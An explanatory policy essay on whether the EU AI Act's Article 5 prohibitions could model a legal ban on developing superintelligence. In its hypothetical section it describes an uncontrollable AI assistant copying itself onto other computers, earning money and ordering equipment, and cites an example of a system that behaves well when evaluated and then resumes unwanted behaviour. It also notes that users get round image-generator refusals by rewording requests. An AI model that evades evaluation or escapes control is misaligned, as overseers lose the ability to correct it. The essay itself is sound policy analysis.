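# The EU AI Act's prohibited practices as a template for banning superintelligence development

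## What the EU AI Act bans and what a superintelligence ban would ban

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on AI. The EU published it in July 2024 and amended it in 2026, and some of its rules will not apply until 2028. Most of the Act sets conditions that a company must meet before it sells or uses certain kinds of AI. Article 5 instead lists AI practices that the EU forbids outright, such as social scoring, which means rating people on their behaviour or personality and treating them worse for a bad score.

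Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it yet, but many leading AI companies say they intend to, and a growing number of scientists, politicians and campaigners want governments to forbid the attempt. Article 5 is an obvious precedent for them to consider, since it is an outright prohibition on certain AI practices and is already in force across the EU. However, Article 5 forbids things that people do with AI, while a superintelligence ban would forbid making a kind of AI, whatever its makers meant to do with it. This difference raises the question of whether a list of banned uses can serve as the model for banning the creation of something.

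### Risk tiers for systems, a separate chapter for models

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose AI models by their capabilities, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note since updated to October 2026.

The Act sorts AI systems into four tiers, which the European Commission's *AI Act* page shows as a pyramid. The top tier, "unacceptable risk", covers the practices banned by Article 5. The second covers high-risk systems, such as software that scores exams, sorts job applications or decides who gets a loan. These are lawful, but their makers and users must meet a long set of requirements. The Digital Omnibus, the 2026 regulation that amended the Act, postponed the start of those requirements to December 2027 and August 2028. The third tier carries transparency duties, such as marking AI-generated images as AI-generated.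 Most AI falls into the fourth tier, which the Act leaves largely unregulated.

The EU AI Act assigns a system to a risk tier mostly by how it is used. For example, an employer who uses software to infer employees' emotions from their faces breaks Article 5, unless the purpose is medical or safety-related. In other settings, the same software is classed as high-risk rather than banned. This kind of prohibition is a use-based ban, which defines what is forbidden by purpose, context or effect on people. A capability-based ban would apply to systems based on what they can do, regardless of how anyone uses them.

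The Commission's original 2021 scheme consisted only of the tiers. During the negotiations, the Council (the member states' governments) and the Parliament added a chapter on general-purpose AI models, the kind that OpenAI, Google and Mistral make. The tiers did not suit these models, because a model that writes code, translates contracts and tutors children has no single use by which to rank it.

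The added chapter therefore regulates models by capability. Its strictest rules fall on models with systemic risk, which is risk specific to "high-impact capabilities". The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models on record. The law presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The chapter has applied since August 2025 and became enforceable a year later, according to Euronews's *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). According to AFP's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026), the EU maintains that the law is strong enough because it makes companies assess and mitigate risks under threat of large fines or even bans.

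The Act already has both parts that a superintelligence ban would need, an outright prohibition and a legal category based on capability. But they are in different chapters, and no one has combined them. The prohibitions are not based on general capability, and the chapter that classifies models by capability imposes duties rather than bans.

### Who and what Article 5 covers

Several ordinary-looking words in Article 5 have fixed meanings, and much depends on those meanings. Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces them from the consolidated text of the Act, which includes the 2026 amendments.

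The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs, such as predictions, content or decisions, that can affect the world around it. The definition sets no upper limit on capability, so it would cover a superintelligent system. A general-purpose AI model is a component that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build into many different products. For example, a chatbot is a system, and the language model that generates its answers is a model. Article 5 covers only systems, so its wording does not include a model that nobody has yet built into one, however capable the model is.

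The provider is whoever develops a system or model, or has one developed, and supplies it under their own name. The deployer is whoever uses a system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. A bank that buys a credit-scoring tool is a deployer, and the firm that sold it the tool is the provider.

Then there are the acts themselves. Nearly every entry in Article 5 forbids the same three:

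- placing on the market, which is making a system available on the EU market for the first time;
- putting into service, which is supplying a system to a deployer for first use, or for the supplier's own use in the EU, for its intended purpose;
- use, which the Act does not define.

Article 5 of the EU AI Act prohibits placing certain AI systems on the market, putting them into service or using them, but it does not prohibit building them. The Act also excludes research, testing and development from its scope until a system or model reaches the market or goes into service, except for testing in real-world conditions. By contrast, the first article of the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would bar member states from developing or deploying superintelligence, or seeking to do either. A laboratory that trained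 such a system but never released or used it would breach a law written on those lines, but not Article 5.

### The ten prohibited practices

Article 5 now has ten entries. Eight have applied since 2 February 2025. The Digital Omnibus inserted two more, lettered (ba) and (bb), and these took effect on 2 December 2026, as Jarovsky noted that day in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). Published counts vary. The European Commission speaks of nine practices because it treats the two additions as one, whereas the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) counts them separately. The number ten comes from the lettered points in the amended text, which another law firm sets out in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). In brief, the entries cover AI systems for:

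- (a) manipulating or deceiving people in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm;
- (b) exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation, with the same kind of harm;
- (ba) generating or altering realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's consent;
- (bb) generating or altering child sexual abuse material;
- (c) social scoring that leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated part of life;
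- (d) predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits;
- (e) building facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping of the internet or CCTV footage;
- (f) inferring emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons;
- (g) sorting individuals by biometric data to infer such things as race, political opinions, religion or sexual orientation;
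- (h) identifying people remotely and in real time in public spaces for law enforcement, outside three narrow purposes such as searching for abduction victims.

The last entry forbids only use, so a company may still sell the equipment.

The preamble to the European Union's Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), describes Article 5 of the AI Act as covering practices that are "particularly harmful and abusive", contradict certain EU values and violate certain fundamental rights. That description fits the list well, because for each entry one can picture a particular person being tricked, scored, digitally undressed or tracked. No entry covers systems that their own makers cannot control, which is the main worry about superintelligence.

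Article 5 and the international debate on AI "red lines", meaning things AI should never do or be used to do, seem to address rather different dangers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) compares existing rules with that debate. The debate is largely about capabilities, and its proposals would require developers to show, before release, that a model lacks some specified dangerous ability. One campaign, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, reports emerging agreement on six areas: mass manipulation, children's safety, loss of control, help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and lethal autonomous weapons. Article 5's bans on face scraping, on inferring political opinions from biometric data and on real-time identification fall outside all six, although entry (a) covers manipulation and (bb) protects children.

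### Why some people want to prohibit superintelligence

By late 2026, the strongest AI models can often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. The models are not yet superintelligent, since they still fail at plenty of work that human professionals do routinely, but the gap has narrowed quickly.

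The best-known call for a prohibition is the Statement on Superintelligence, published on 22 October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Its operative text is a single sentence, in which the signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is broad scientific consensus that development can proceed safely and controllably, and strong public support for it. The unusual mix of signatories included Prince Harry and Geoffrey Hinton (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025), as well as Steve Bannon. More than 50,000 people had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

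They argue that companies are openly trying to build AI that outperforms everyone at nearly everything, and hope to do so within about a decade, but that nobody knows how to control such a system. If it went wrong, the damage could range from people losing their economic role and their liberties to human extinction. They also argue that narrower tools that humans can control could provide much of what people want from AI, in medicine for example. Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), the institute's press release, adds a poll of Americans. In it, 64% held that nobody should develop superintelligence before scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the present course of unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, turned the second figure into a claim that 95% of Americans do not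 want a race to superintelligence. That is a stretch, because a person can dislike unregulated development without wanting a prohibition. The 64% figure is the relevant one here, though it covers only Americans.

The statement and the press release describe superintelligence differently, which would cause trouble for anyone drafting a legal definition from them. The statement's introductory paragraph describes AI that can significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks. The press release uses "most" cognitive tasks, which is a much lower bar. The difference hardly matters in a petition, but in a statute it could determine which laboratories are breaking the law.

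The policy analyst Dean Ball, one of the statement's sharper critics, made a similar complaint. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed the statement, records Ball's exchange with Tegmark. Ball argued that the statement was pleasant to sign only because it left out the implementation. He said that without worldwide coordination someone would build superintelligence soon after it became possible, and that a body strong enough to stop everyone would itself be dangerous. He also did not see how existing research could continue under the "until it is safe" condition. Tegmark answered that people rightly demanded an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that restrictions on child labour are far easier to implement.

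Tegmark seems right that people signing a petition can reasonably say what they want stopped before they have worked out how to stop it. But whoever writes the law has to answer Ball's questions. Mowshowitz offers the start of an answer. He reads the statement as aimed only at actions with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence, which would leave ordinary AI development alone. Lawmakers would still have to define those actions.

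The computer scientist Stuart Russell, another signatory, described the statement as a proposal to require adequate safety measures for a technology that its own developers think might cause human extinction, rather than a ban in the usual sense. This distinction matters for drafting because the statement includes two conditions for ending its prohibition, while Article 5 includes none, although several of its entries have exceptions.

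The idea of banning superintelligence has since moved from petitions towards legislation. Perrigo reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) that lawmakers had introduced bills in the United States and the United Kingdom. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), Miotti urged governments to act now rather than wait for another warning shot.

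### Two senses of "template"

Someone who proposes Article 5 as a template for such a ban could mean either of two things.

Treating Article 5 as a template could mean putting the ban in Article 5 itself. The EU would add superintelligence as an eleventh entry on the list of prohibited practices, alongside social scoring. The new entry would come with the Act's existing definitions, three forbidden acts, exclusions, regulators and fines. That would save a great deal of work, but the ban would also be subject to whatever in the Act does not suit it.

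Calling Article 5 a template could also mean that it is a model to copy. The drafters of a national bill, a treaty or a separate EU regulation could borrow its form, a short list of named practices with any exceptions written into the entries, without adopting the rest of the Act. They would then have to choose their own regulator and set their own penalties.

A serious objection to one of these proposals may be trivial for the other. The clearest example is the Act's exclusion of research and development. A new Article 5 entry on developing superintelligence would have little effect unless the EU also amended that exclusion, whereas a drafter in London or Washington could leave it out. That drafter would find it harder to avoid the list's use-based wording, which is a large part of the template.

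## How the original prohibitions are built around uses

The use-based wording of Article 5 has roots older than the AI Act. In 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 experts to write ethics guidelines for AI. According to Klöver and Fanta's *No red lines*, two of them, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger and the Zalando developer Urs Bergmann, drew up a list of things that nobody in Europe should do with AI, including researching autonomous weapons, scoring citizens, automatically identifying people by their faces, and using covert AI systems. Industry representatives, who held half the seats, pressed the group to drop the term "red lines", and it did. In slides for a March 2019 panel, Metzinger (2019) complained that no non-negotiable red lines were left.

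In Klöver and Fanta's account, superintelligence also came up, but in a separate section on long-term risks rather than in the list of red lines. Metzinger and others had warned there of systems so intelligent that they become independent, which Metzinger thought very unlikely but did not want to ignore. Two other members, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to withdraw if the warning stayed. Only a footnote survived, recording that many members considered such risks unrealistic. Häggström (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, recalled working with Metzinger late in the process on text for the guidelines, none of which reached the final version.

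The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act contained four bans: on subliminal manipulation, on exploiting vulnerable groups, on social scoring by public authorities, and on live biometric identification by the police. These covered two of Metzinger's four subjects. Of the other two, disguised AI was made subject to transparency duties, and purely military systems fell outside the Act. By 2024 the Parliament and the Council had added bans on crime prediction, face scraping, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation, bringing the total to eight. They had also extended the manipulation ban beyond subliminal techniques and the social scoring ban to private companies.

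### The manipulation ban, element by element

The ban on manipulation is the most complex of the eight and the most likely to matter for a very capable AI. Its full text is on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a reference site run by the Future of Life Institute. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), published two days after the bans took effect, lists four conditions that must all be met for the ban to apply. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means, but the Commission wrote them for the national authorities that enforce the bans.

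The ban applies only if someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it, and the system deploys a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. The Act doesn't define these terms, but the European Commission takes subliminal techniques to be those that work outside a person's awareness, such as an image flashed too fast to notice. Manipulative techniques undermine free choice, often by exploiting biases or tailoring messages to someone's weaknesses. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information, as when a chatbot imitates a relative's voice to run a scam. A chatbot's ordinary factual errors will usually fall outside the ban if the provider has warned users about them and taken precautions.

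According to the guidelines, a system can learn manipulative or deceptive behaviour in training, because its data contain many examples or because deception improves its performance on the task. The ban may still apply, even if no human intended that behaviour. The prohibition is therefore less purely use-based than it looks, since it can cover what the system does on its own.

The technique must also have the objective or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour. This means that it appreciably impairs their ability to make an informed decision, and they make a decision they would not otherwise have made. The European Commission borrows here from EU consumer law, under which a regulator need only show that a practice is likely to sway the average consumer. Where the manipulation is personalised, a regulator may look at the particular individual instead. Open persuasion remains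 lawful if the system gives accurate information, makes its aims plain and leaves people free to weigh up what it tells them. This distinction would be hard to apply to a superhumanly persuasive AI, because the guidelines also treat influence that people notice but cannot resist as manipulation.

The last condition is that the manipulation causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to the person manipulated or to anyone else. The harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. Deaths and serious injuries meet the threshold, but bruises normally do not, and neither does the discomfort a person feels when a chatbot subliminally steers them away from smoking. For harms between these extremes, regulators should consider how many people the system affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether the damage is lasting.

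A plausible chain of causes has to connect the technique, the decision and the harm. Whether the ban applies also depends largely on what the provider could reasonably have foreseen and what it did about it. The European Commission gives the example of a wellbeing chatbot that encourages some users to exercise without rest or water until they might have a heart attack. Although the provider meant only to promote healthy living, the ban applies if the chatbot is capable of this effect and the provider has not taken suitable precautions. But changes in a user's behaviour caused by private troubles that the provider could not have known about do not count against it.

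The harm condition can cover a catastrophe, since mass death is plainly significant harm and the entry covers harm to groups. But the harm has to result from a human decision that the system has corrupted. The ban might therefore apply to an AI that tricked an engineer into shutting down a power grid, but it would not apply to one that broke into the grid's computers and shut it down itself.

### How the other entries vary the pattern

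The ban on exploiting vulnerability still requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, but it depends on who the victim is instead of how the system works on them. One of the European Commission's examples is a toy that rewards children for climbing furniture and handling sharp objects. A regulator does not have to show that the toy impaired a child's ability to make an informed decision, because the law assumes that this ability is already limited. Loneliness alone does not make someone vulnerable under the ban, because anyone can be lonely.

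The ban on social scoring has no threshold of significant harm. It applies when a system rates people over a period of time on their social behaviour or personal characteristics, and the score leads, or could lead, to worse treatment. The treatment must also be unjustified, out of proportion to what the person did, or in a part of life unrelated to the one the data came from. The same software can therefore be lawful or unlawful depending on the data it uses and how people are treated as a result. A bank may score a loan applicant on income and debts. On the European Commission's reading, a tax office may not select returns for inspection based on taxpayers' social habits, and a municipality may not withdraw benefits from residents who return library books late.

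The Act prohibits using AI to predict that someone will offend based "solely" on a profile or personality traits, such as nationality, debts or type of car. AI may still support a human assessment that already rests on objective and verifiable facts linked to a crime. Adding a token fact would not exempt a system from the ban, because the European Commission expects any further factor to be "real, substantial and meaningful".

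The ban on emotion recognition depends on where the system is used and what kind of data it uses. A call centre may not use AI to detect anger in its employees' voices, but this entry does not stop it from doing the same to its customers. The ban covers only systems that use biometric data, meaning data about a person's body or movements. It applies to software that infers an employee's mood from the rhythm of their typing, but not from the words they typed. The ban on biometric categorisation depends on what the user wants to find out. It covers a system that claims to read religion from people's faces, but not one that sorts people by eye colour.

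Live biometric identification carries the most conditions. Three exceptions let the police use it to find missing people and certain victims, to prevent imminent threats to life or terrorist attacks, and to locate suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. Even then, the police need a national law that permits the practice, an assessment of its effect on fundamental rights, and prior approval from a court or an independent authority, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. In an emergency, they may start without approval if they apply for it within 24 hours.

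This entry is in effect a ban with a licensing system attached. Those who want to prohibit superintelligence only until it is safe could use it as a model, since Article 5 can evidently include detailed conditions and a body that decides whether someone has met them.

### The entry closest to a ban on building

Of the prohibitions, the one on face scraping comes closest to banning the making of something. It is meant to prevent the creation of facial recognition databases, and anyone who runs the scraper violates it even before the database is searched for a face.

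Two points in the European Commission's reading of the entry are relevant to a superintelligence ban. First, the entry covers a database that could be used for facial recognition, even if that is not its only purpose, which is close to a test of capability. Second, a company cannot avoid the ban by collecting data on one group of people at a time if the end result is the same as untargeted scraping. A law against building superintelligence would need a similar rule for developers who split the work into stages that look harmless on their own.

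Still, the entry restricts building a database only indirectly, through the AI tool that collects the faces. It does not cover someone who scrapes faces without AI, or who scrapes them to train a model that generates pictures of imaginary people, because such a model does not recognise real ones. So the one original entry that concerns building something still allows AI models to be built. A drafter could copy this approach by forbidding the use of AI tools to build superintelligence, but would then have to deal with the Act's exclusion of research.

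### Systems and practices, but not models

The European Commission applies Article 5's bans to general-purpose AI as well as to systems built for a single purpose. It expects providers not to release a system that is reasonably likely to behave in a forbidden way, or that customers are reasonably likely to use directly for a forbidden practice. For a chatbot that might manipulate people, this means building in safeguards before release. A provider of emotion recognition software, however, often cannot know whether customers will use it at work, where the practice is banned. In cases like this, the Commission mainly expects the provider to prohibit the forbidden use in its terms, give proper instructions and act when it learns of misuse.

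The bans nevertheless extend only to AI systems. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that Article 5 forbids practices involving AI systems, whereas the Act's high-risk chapter classifies the systems themselves. It adds that the Commission's guidelines deal with general-purpose systems and not with the models underneath them.

Each prohibition requires a person whom a system deceives, scores or scans. A model does none of these things to anyone until a developer connects it to an interface and somebody gives it a task. Four of the prohibitions, from crime prediction to biometric categorisation, are narrower still, because they forbid putting a system into service only if this is done "for this specific purpose". It would be hard to argue that a company supplying a general-purpose tool had supplied it for the prohibited purpose.

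### Why the list names uses

Recital 28, one of the numbered paragraphs that explain the Act's aims before its articles begin, gives the reason for this design. It lists the values at stake as human dignity, freedom, equality, democracy and the rule of law, along with the rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The European Commission's overview of the bans names ten such rights and freedoms, including privacy, data protection, freedom of assembly and the presumption of innocence. It does not include the right to life, which a superintelligence ban would most naturally invoke.

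A list of prohibitions grounded in rights almost has to be a list of uses, because anyone who objects that something violates a right has to identify whose right it is and what someone did to them. A powerful model that nobody has run yet has not violated anyone's privacy or dignity.

There is a good case for drafting bans in this way. The victims are identifiable, and they can complain. A regulator can often establish the facts from what a company collected, whom it scored or where it put its cameras, without having to settle any scientific dispute about what AI might one day do. (Manipulation is harder to prove, because it depends on what somebody would otherwise have decided.)

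Use-based bans also keep valuable applications legal. An employer may not use software to watch for boredom, but on the European Commission's reading the same software may be used to help an autistic employee, which a ban on the technology would have prevented. Use-based bans should also remain applicable as AI changes. The Future of Privacy Forum observes that an article aimed at practices can cover AI agents, or any later form of AI, as soon as they produce a listed result. A year after the bans took effect, no authority had announced any enforcement action under them, so it is unknown how well they work against an uncooperative company.

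### A superintelligent research assistant under the eight entries

Suppose a company builds a superintelligent research assistant. It plans and runs scientific projects better than any human team, and the company sells access to universities, hospitals and businesses across the EU. Nobody means to misuse it, but there is no known way to keep it under human control. Neither training the assistant nor its being superintelligent would be enough to breach any of the original prohibitions.

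| Entry | What would have to happen | Who would be in breach, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | The assistant manipulates or deceives people into decisions that are likely to cause significant harm | The company, from release, if it could foresee the harm and took too few precautions; a customer, on using it this way |
| Exploiting vulnerability | It plays on people's poverty, age or disability, for example to recruit them for a dangerous trial | The company, from release, on the same conditions; a customer, on using it this way |
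| Social scoring | A university has it rate staff on their private lives and treats low scorers worse | The university, when it uses the scores |
| Crime prediction | A police force has it predict offending from personality profiles alone | The police force, when it runs the predictions |
| Face scraping | A customer has it collect faces indiscriminately from the internet into a searchable database | The customer, when the collecting starts |
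| Emotion recognition | A laboratory has it read employees' moods from their faces or voices, with no medical or safety reason | The laboratory, when the monitoring starts |
| Biometric categorisation | A customer has it infer individuals' religion or politics from photographs of their faces | The customer, when it makes the inferences |
| Live identification | A police force has it pick people out of a crowd, outside the permitted exceptions | The police force, when it switches the system on |

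In the last six rows, the customer is in breach for giving the assistant a forbidden job. (The company could also be in breach if it had marketed the assistant for that job, except for live identification, where Article 5 forbids only use.) The customer could comply by dropping that job and still use the assistant for everything else.

The manipulation ban might do more. One of the European Commission's examples of deception is a system that learns to recognise when it is being evaluated, behaves well during the evaluation, and then resumes its unwanted behaviour. The Commission calls this particularly dangerous because such a system defies human oversight, and considers that the ban may apply if significant harm is reasonably likely. Of the Commission's examples, this one comes closest to the fear that AI will escape its makers' control.

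The research assistant does not fit this example easily. The person deceived would presumably be the evaluator, and the corrupted decision would be the one to release the assistant or keep it running. The harm would fall on other people, which the wording allows. But the Act does not cover laboratory tests before release, so the ban could apply only once the assistant was on the market or in service. A regulator would then have to detect the deception, and an assistant that had fooled its developers might well fool the regulator too.

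Suppose instead that the assistant pursues a badly chosen goal without deceiving people or trying to influence their judgement. It copies itself onto other computers, earns money and orders laboratory equipment. None of the eight prohibitions applies. The Act leaves other laws in force, such as those against hacking, and these might apply, but a prosecutor would normally need a completed or attempted offence first. Regulators could not easily extend a prohibition to cover this case, since the European Commission wants the prohibitions interpreted narrowly, partly because they carry the Act's highest fines.

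The main argument against use-based bans as a model for prohibiting superintelligence is that they assume the danger lies in what somebody does with an AI system, so that stopping the practice removes the danger. A system that nobody can control is dangerous whatever its owner intends, and it may be too late to act once the system has done something on the list of prohibited practices.

If superintelligence were added to Article 5's list, the new entry would lack nearly everything that makes the eight existing entries precise (the victim, the setting, the source of the data, the forbidden purpose). Its drafter could keep the opening words about placing an AI system on the market, putting it into service or using it, but the rest of the entry would have to describe the system itself. Nobody designed Article 5 for this problem, and the Act has separate rules for the most capable models. Those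 are good reasons to leave the existing entries as they are, but they don't help someone who wants to add a new one.

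## The ban on nudification tools added in 2026

The EU has added to the Article 5 list only once, when the Digital Omnibus inserted entries (ba) and (bb) on non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material. These entries are usually called the nudification ban, after the apps that turn ordinary photographs of people into realistic nudes. They are the first entries whose conditions expressly mention a system's capabilities, so they are the closest Article 5 comes to a capability-based ban.

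### How the ban got into the Digital Omnibus

The ban began as an addition to the Digital Omnibus, which the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to simplify the AI Act and postpone some of its requirements. The Commission's proposal contained no new prohibitions. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) prints the proposal beside the Parliament's amendments, and the Commission's column is blank next to the paragraph on nudification.

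*Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026) describes nudification apps that had been spreading for years, gave away the first few images in exchange for an email address, and had become simple enough for children to use. But Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, drew the most public attention. Soon after Grok gained a picture-editing feature in late December 2025, its users flooded X with sexualised images of women and girls, according to *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* (Seck and Maier, 2026). Regulators quickly opened investigations into X under the EU's platform and data protection laws.

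Those laws did not deal directly with the tools. According to Euronews (2026), the EU had mostly treated nudification as a matter of unlawful content and privacy, and no single law specifically prohibited it. Michael McNamara, one of the two members who steered the omnibus through the Parliament, told Euronews there had been "a big lack of legal certainty". In *Addition to the AI Act*, a policy brief for the human rights organisation AlgorithmWatch, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) write that EU platform law mainly governs how such images spread, and that national criminal laws vary widely. A new Article 5 entry would put responsibility on the companies that supply and use the tools.

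Members of the European Parliament took the initiative on the ban, in Köver's account, and Spain proposed one in the Council. The Law Society Gazette's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) quotes Ireland's AI minister describing her country as "a strong and determined advocate" for the ban. According to Child Helpline International's *EU Agrees to Ban AI Nudifying Tools and AI-Generated CSAM*, child-protection organisations saw the omnibus as a chance to extend the list of prohibited practices.

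Some member states hesitated, more about timing than about the aim. In comments collected by the Council of the European Union (2026), Belgium supported Spain's objective but did not want it to delay the omnibus, and was waiting to hear what the Council's lawyers thought of including the proposal. Germany was still examining it. Timing mattered because the omnibus had to become law before 2 August 2026 to postpone the Act's high-risk requirements, which were due to start that day.

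| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes the omnibus, with no new prohibition |
| Late December 2025 | Grok gains picture editing, and the scandal begins |
| 13 March 2026 | The Council agrees its negotiating position, including a ban |
| 26 March 2026 | The Parliament adopts its own version by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions |
| 7 May 2026 | Negotiators for the two institutions reach a deal |
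| 16 June 2026 | The Parliament approves the final text by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions |
| 29 June 2026 | The Council approves it |
| 24 July 2026 | The EU publishes the law, which enters into force three days later |
| 2 December 2026 | The two prohibitions start to apply |

The EU went from scandal to final approval in about six months, compared with three years for the AI Act itself. The votes are poor evidence of how popular the ban was, because the European Parliament was voting on the whole omnibus, including the postponements and relief for smaller companies. Abstentions rose sharply between March and June, but it is unclear from the totals whether the ban contributed to the increase.

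### The final wording

Both entries open with the usual three acts, which a new paragraph, 1a, then narrows. In the final text, the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a company can break the ban by:

- supplying an AI system whose intended purpose is to generate or alter the forbidden material;
- supplying a system that foreseeably and reproducibly does so without significant technical modification, if the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards;
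- using a system for the purpose of generating or altering such material.

The rule on intended purpose works much like the older prohibitions. If a website advertises that it can undress people in photographs, its legality under this rule depends only on whether the people pictured consented. A provider that wants to offer a lawful tool for intimate images has to build in a reliable way to collect and demonstrate that consent.

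The rule on use applies to deployers. It covers a business that bypasses a chatbot's strong safeguards to make a forbidden image, but not one that produces such an image by accident. It also does not cover someone who uses a poorly safeguarded image generator to draw landscapes, even though the provider should not have released the generator in that state. Because private users are not deployers, a teenager who uses AI to undress a classmate in a photograph for his own amusement seems to fall outside Article 5, though criminal law may still apply to him.

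The legislators defined the scope of entry (ba) in unusual detail. It covers only realistic depictions of an identifiable person, and the preamble lists the relevant body parts. It excludes cartoons and virtual fitting rooms that expose nothing intimate. It also excludes brightening an existing nude photograph or changing its background, because neither edit increases what the picture exposes.

Entry (bb) is broader in that it also covers wholly synthetic child sexual abuse material, which may show no real child. The preamble justifies this partly by the risk that such material normalises and perpetuates sexual violence against children. This is a modest departure from the pattern of the original list, in which somebody has to be deceived, scored or scanned. It helps advocates of a superintelligence ban because it shows that an entry can rest partly on a danger to people in general.

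### How missing safeguards can make a general-purpose system unlawful

The rule on missing safeguards is the part of the ban most relevant to superintelligence because it applies regardless of what the provider intended. The test is whether the system's "design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functionalities" make the forbidden output foreseeable and reproducible.

A company that sells a general photo editor can breach the ban even if it has never mentioned nudity in its marketing. If the editor turns a colleague's portrait into a nude whenever a user asks, the company is in breach unless it has taken reasonable and adequate precautions. If the editor does this only after someone has retrained the underlying model on pornography, the company is probably not in breach, because retraining looks like a significant technical modification. Rewording a refused request would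 not count as one. Köver also reads the ban as covering general image generators and chatbots, but only the part of those systems that generates the forbidden content.

The ban does not cover a model merely because it can produce the prohibited images. According to the preamble, the ban should not stop providers from "developing the technical capabilities" to generate or alter images, and the Parliament's March version already contained a similar assurance. A company may therefore train a model that could produce every picture the entries describe, and may keep it in its laboratory without safeguards or sell it with good ones.

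The preamble gives examples of suitable safeguards. A provider can remove sexual material from the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, filter inputs and outputs, restrict how customers may use the system, monitor for abuse, and act on complaints. It need not do all of these. The measures must be reasonable for the particular system, and they are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of forbidden output. Providers must account for foreseeable misuse, including ways of getting around the safeguards, and correct problems they observe or others report.

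The Parliament's March text had exempted providers with "effective" safety measures. The final standard is more detailed and perhaps a little more forgiving, because a provider can meet it even if its filters occasionally fail. OpenAI and Google already block requests for nude images of real people, but Köver notes that users can get round the blocks, and the law does not specify how often such protections can fail and still be adequate.

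The European Commission's 2025 guidelines predate the new entries, so they don't cover them. According to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026), the Commission was consulting on draft guidelines for the ban on the day it took effect, and the consultation runs until 8 January 2027. Until the Commission finalizes the guidelines, providers must judge for themselves what is reasonable.

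### AlgorithmWatch on scope and liability

AlgorithmWatch's brief came out in April 2026, between the Parliament's first vote and the deal. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann supported the ban but worried about drafting it too broadly. They mainly argued that nobody can guarantee a safeguard will hold, since users share methods for defeating them in online forums. A law that held providers responsible for every conceivable misuse would therefore punish companies that had done their best. They wanted the ban to cover only systems without adequate safeguards, and not those whose safeguards take considerable effort to bypass.

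They were particularly concerned about open-source models, which anyone can download and alter. They argued that if a third party strips out the safeguards and builds a nudification app, the third party should be liable, and Article 5 should apply to the new app rather than to the original model. Otherwise the ban could go well beyond its purpose and damage open-source development.

The final law mostly follows their position. It excuses providers whose systems produce the material only after significant modification, and how a provider released its system affects which corrections count as reasonable. On Köver's reading, someone who removes the safeguards from an open model has created a new system and is responsible for it. AlgorithmWatch had also asked that apps and general-purpose AI obtain consent whenever they edit images of real people, except in art and satire, but the law calls for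 a mechanism for collecting consent only where a system is meant for intimate images.

AlgorithmWatch did not think the companies generally needed much protection. Oliver Marsh, its head of technology research, complained that companies say mandatory safeguards slow innovation, and that many European politicians believe this because they fear falling behind in AI.

This way of dividing liability would work badly for superintelligence. It makes sense for image generators because one altered copy does limited damage, and the authorities can pursue whoever altered it. If a developer published a superintelligent model and someone else removed its safeguards, holding that person responsible would do little to remedy any resulting harm. No safeguard is certain to hold, which is a good reason to tolerate some failures in image generators but one of the better reasons to ban a system that might cause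 a catastrophe the first time its safeguards fail.

### How far the precedent goes

The nudification ban shows that Article 5's list of prohibited practices can be extended. The Parliament and the Council added the ban within months, without waiting for the Commission to propose it, in a law otherwise intended to make the Act less burdensome. Campaigners for a superintelligence ban can reasonably cite this.

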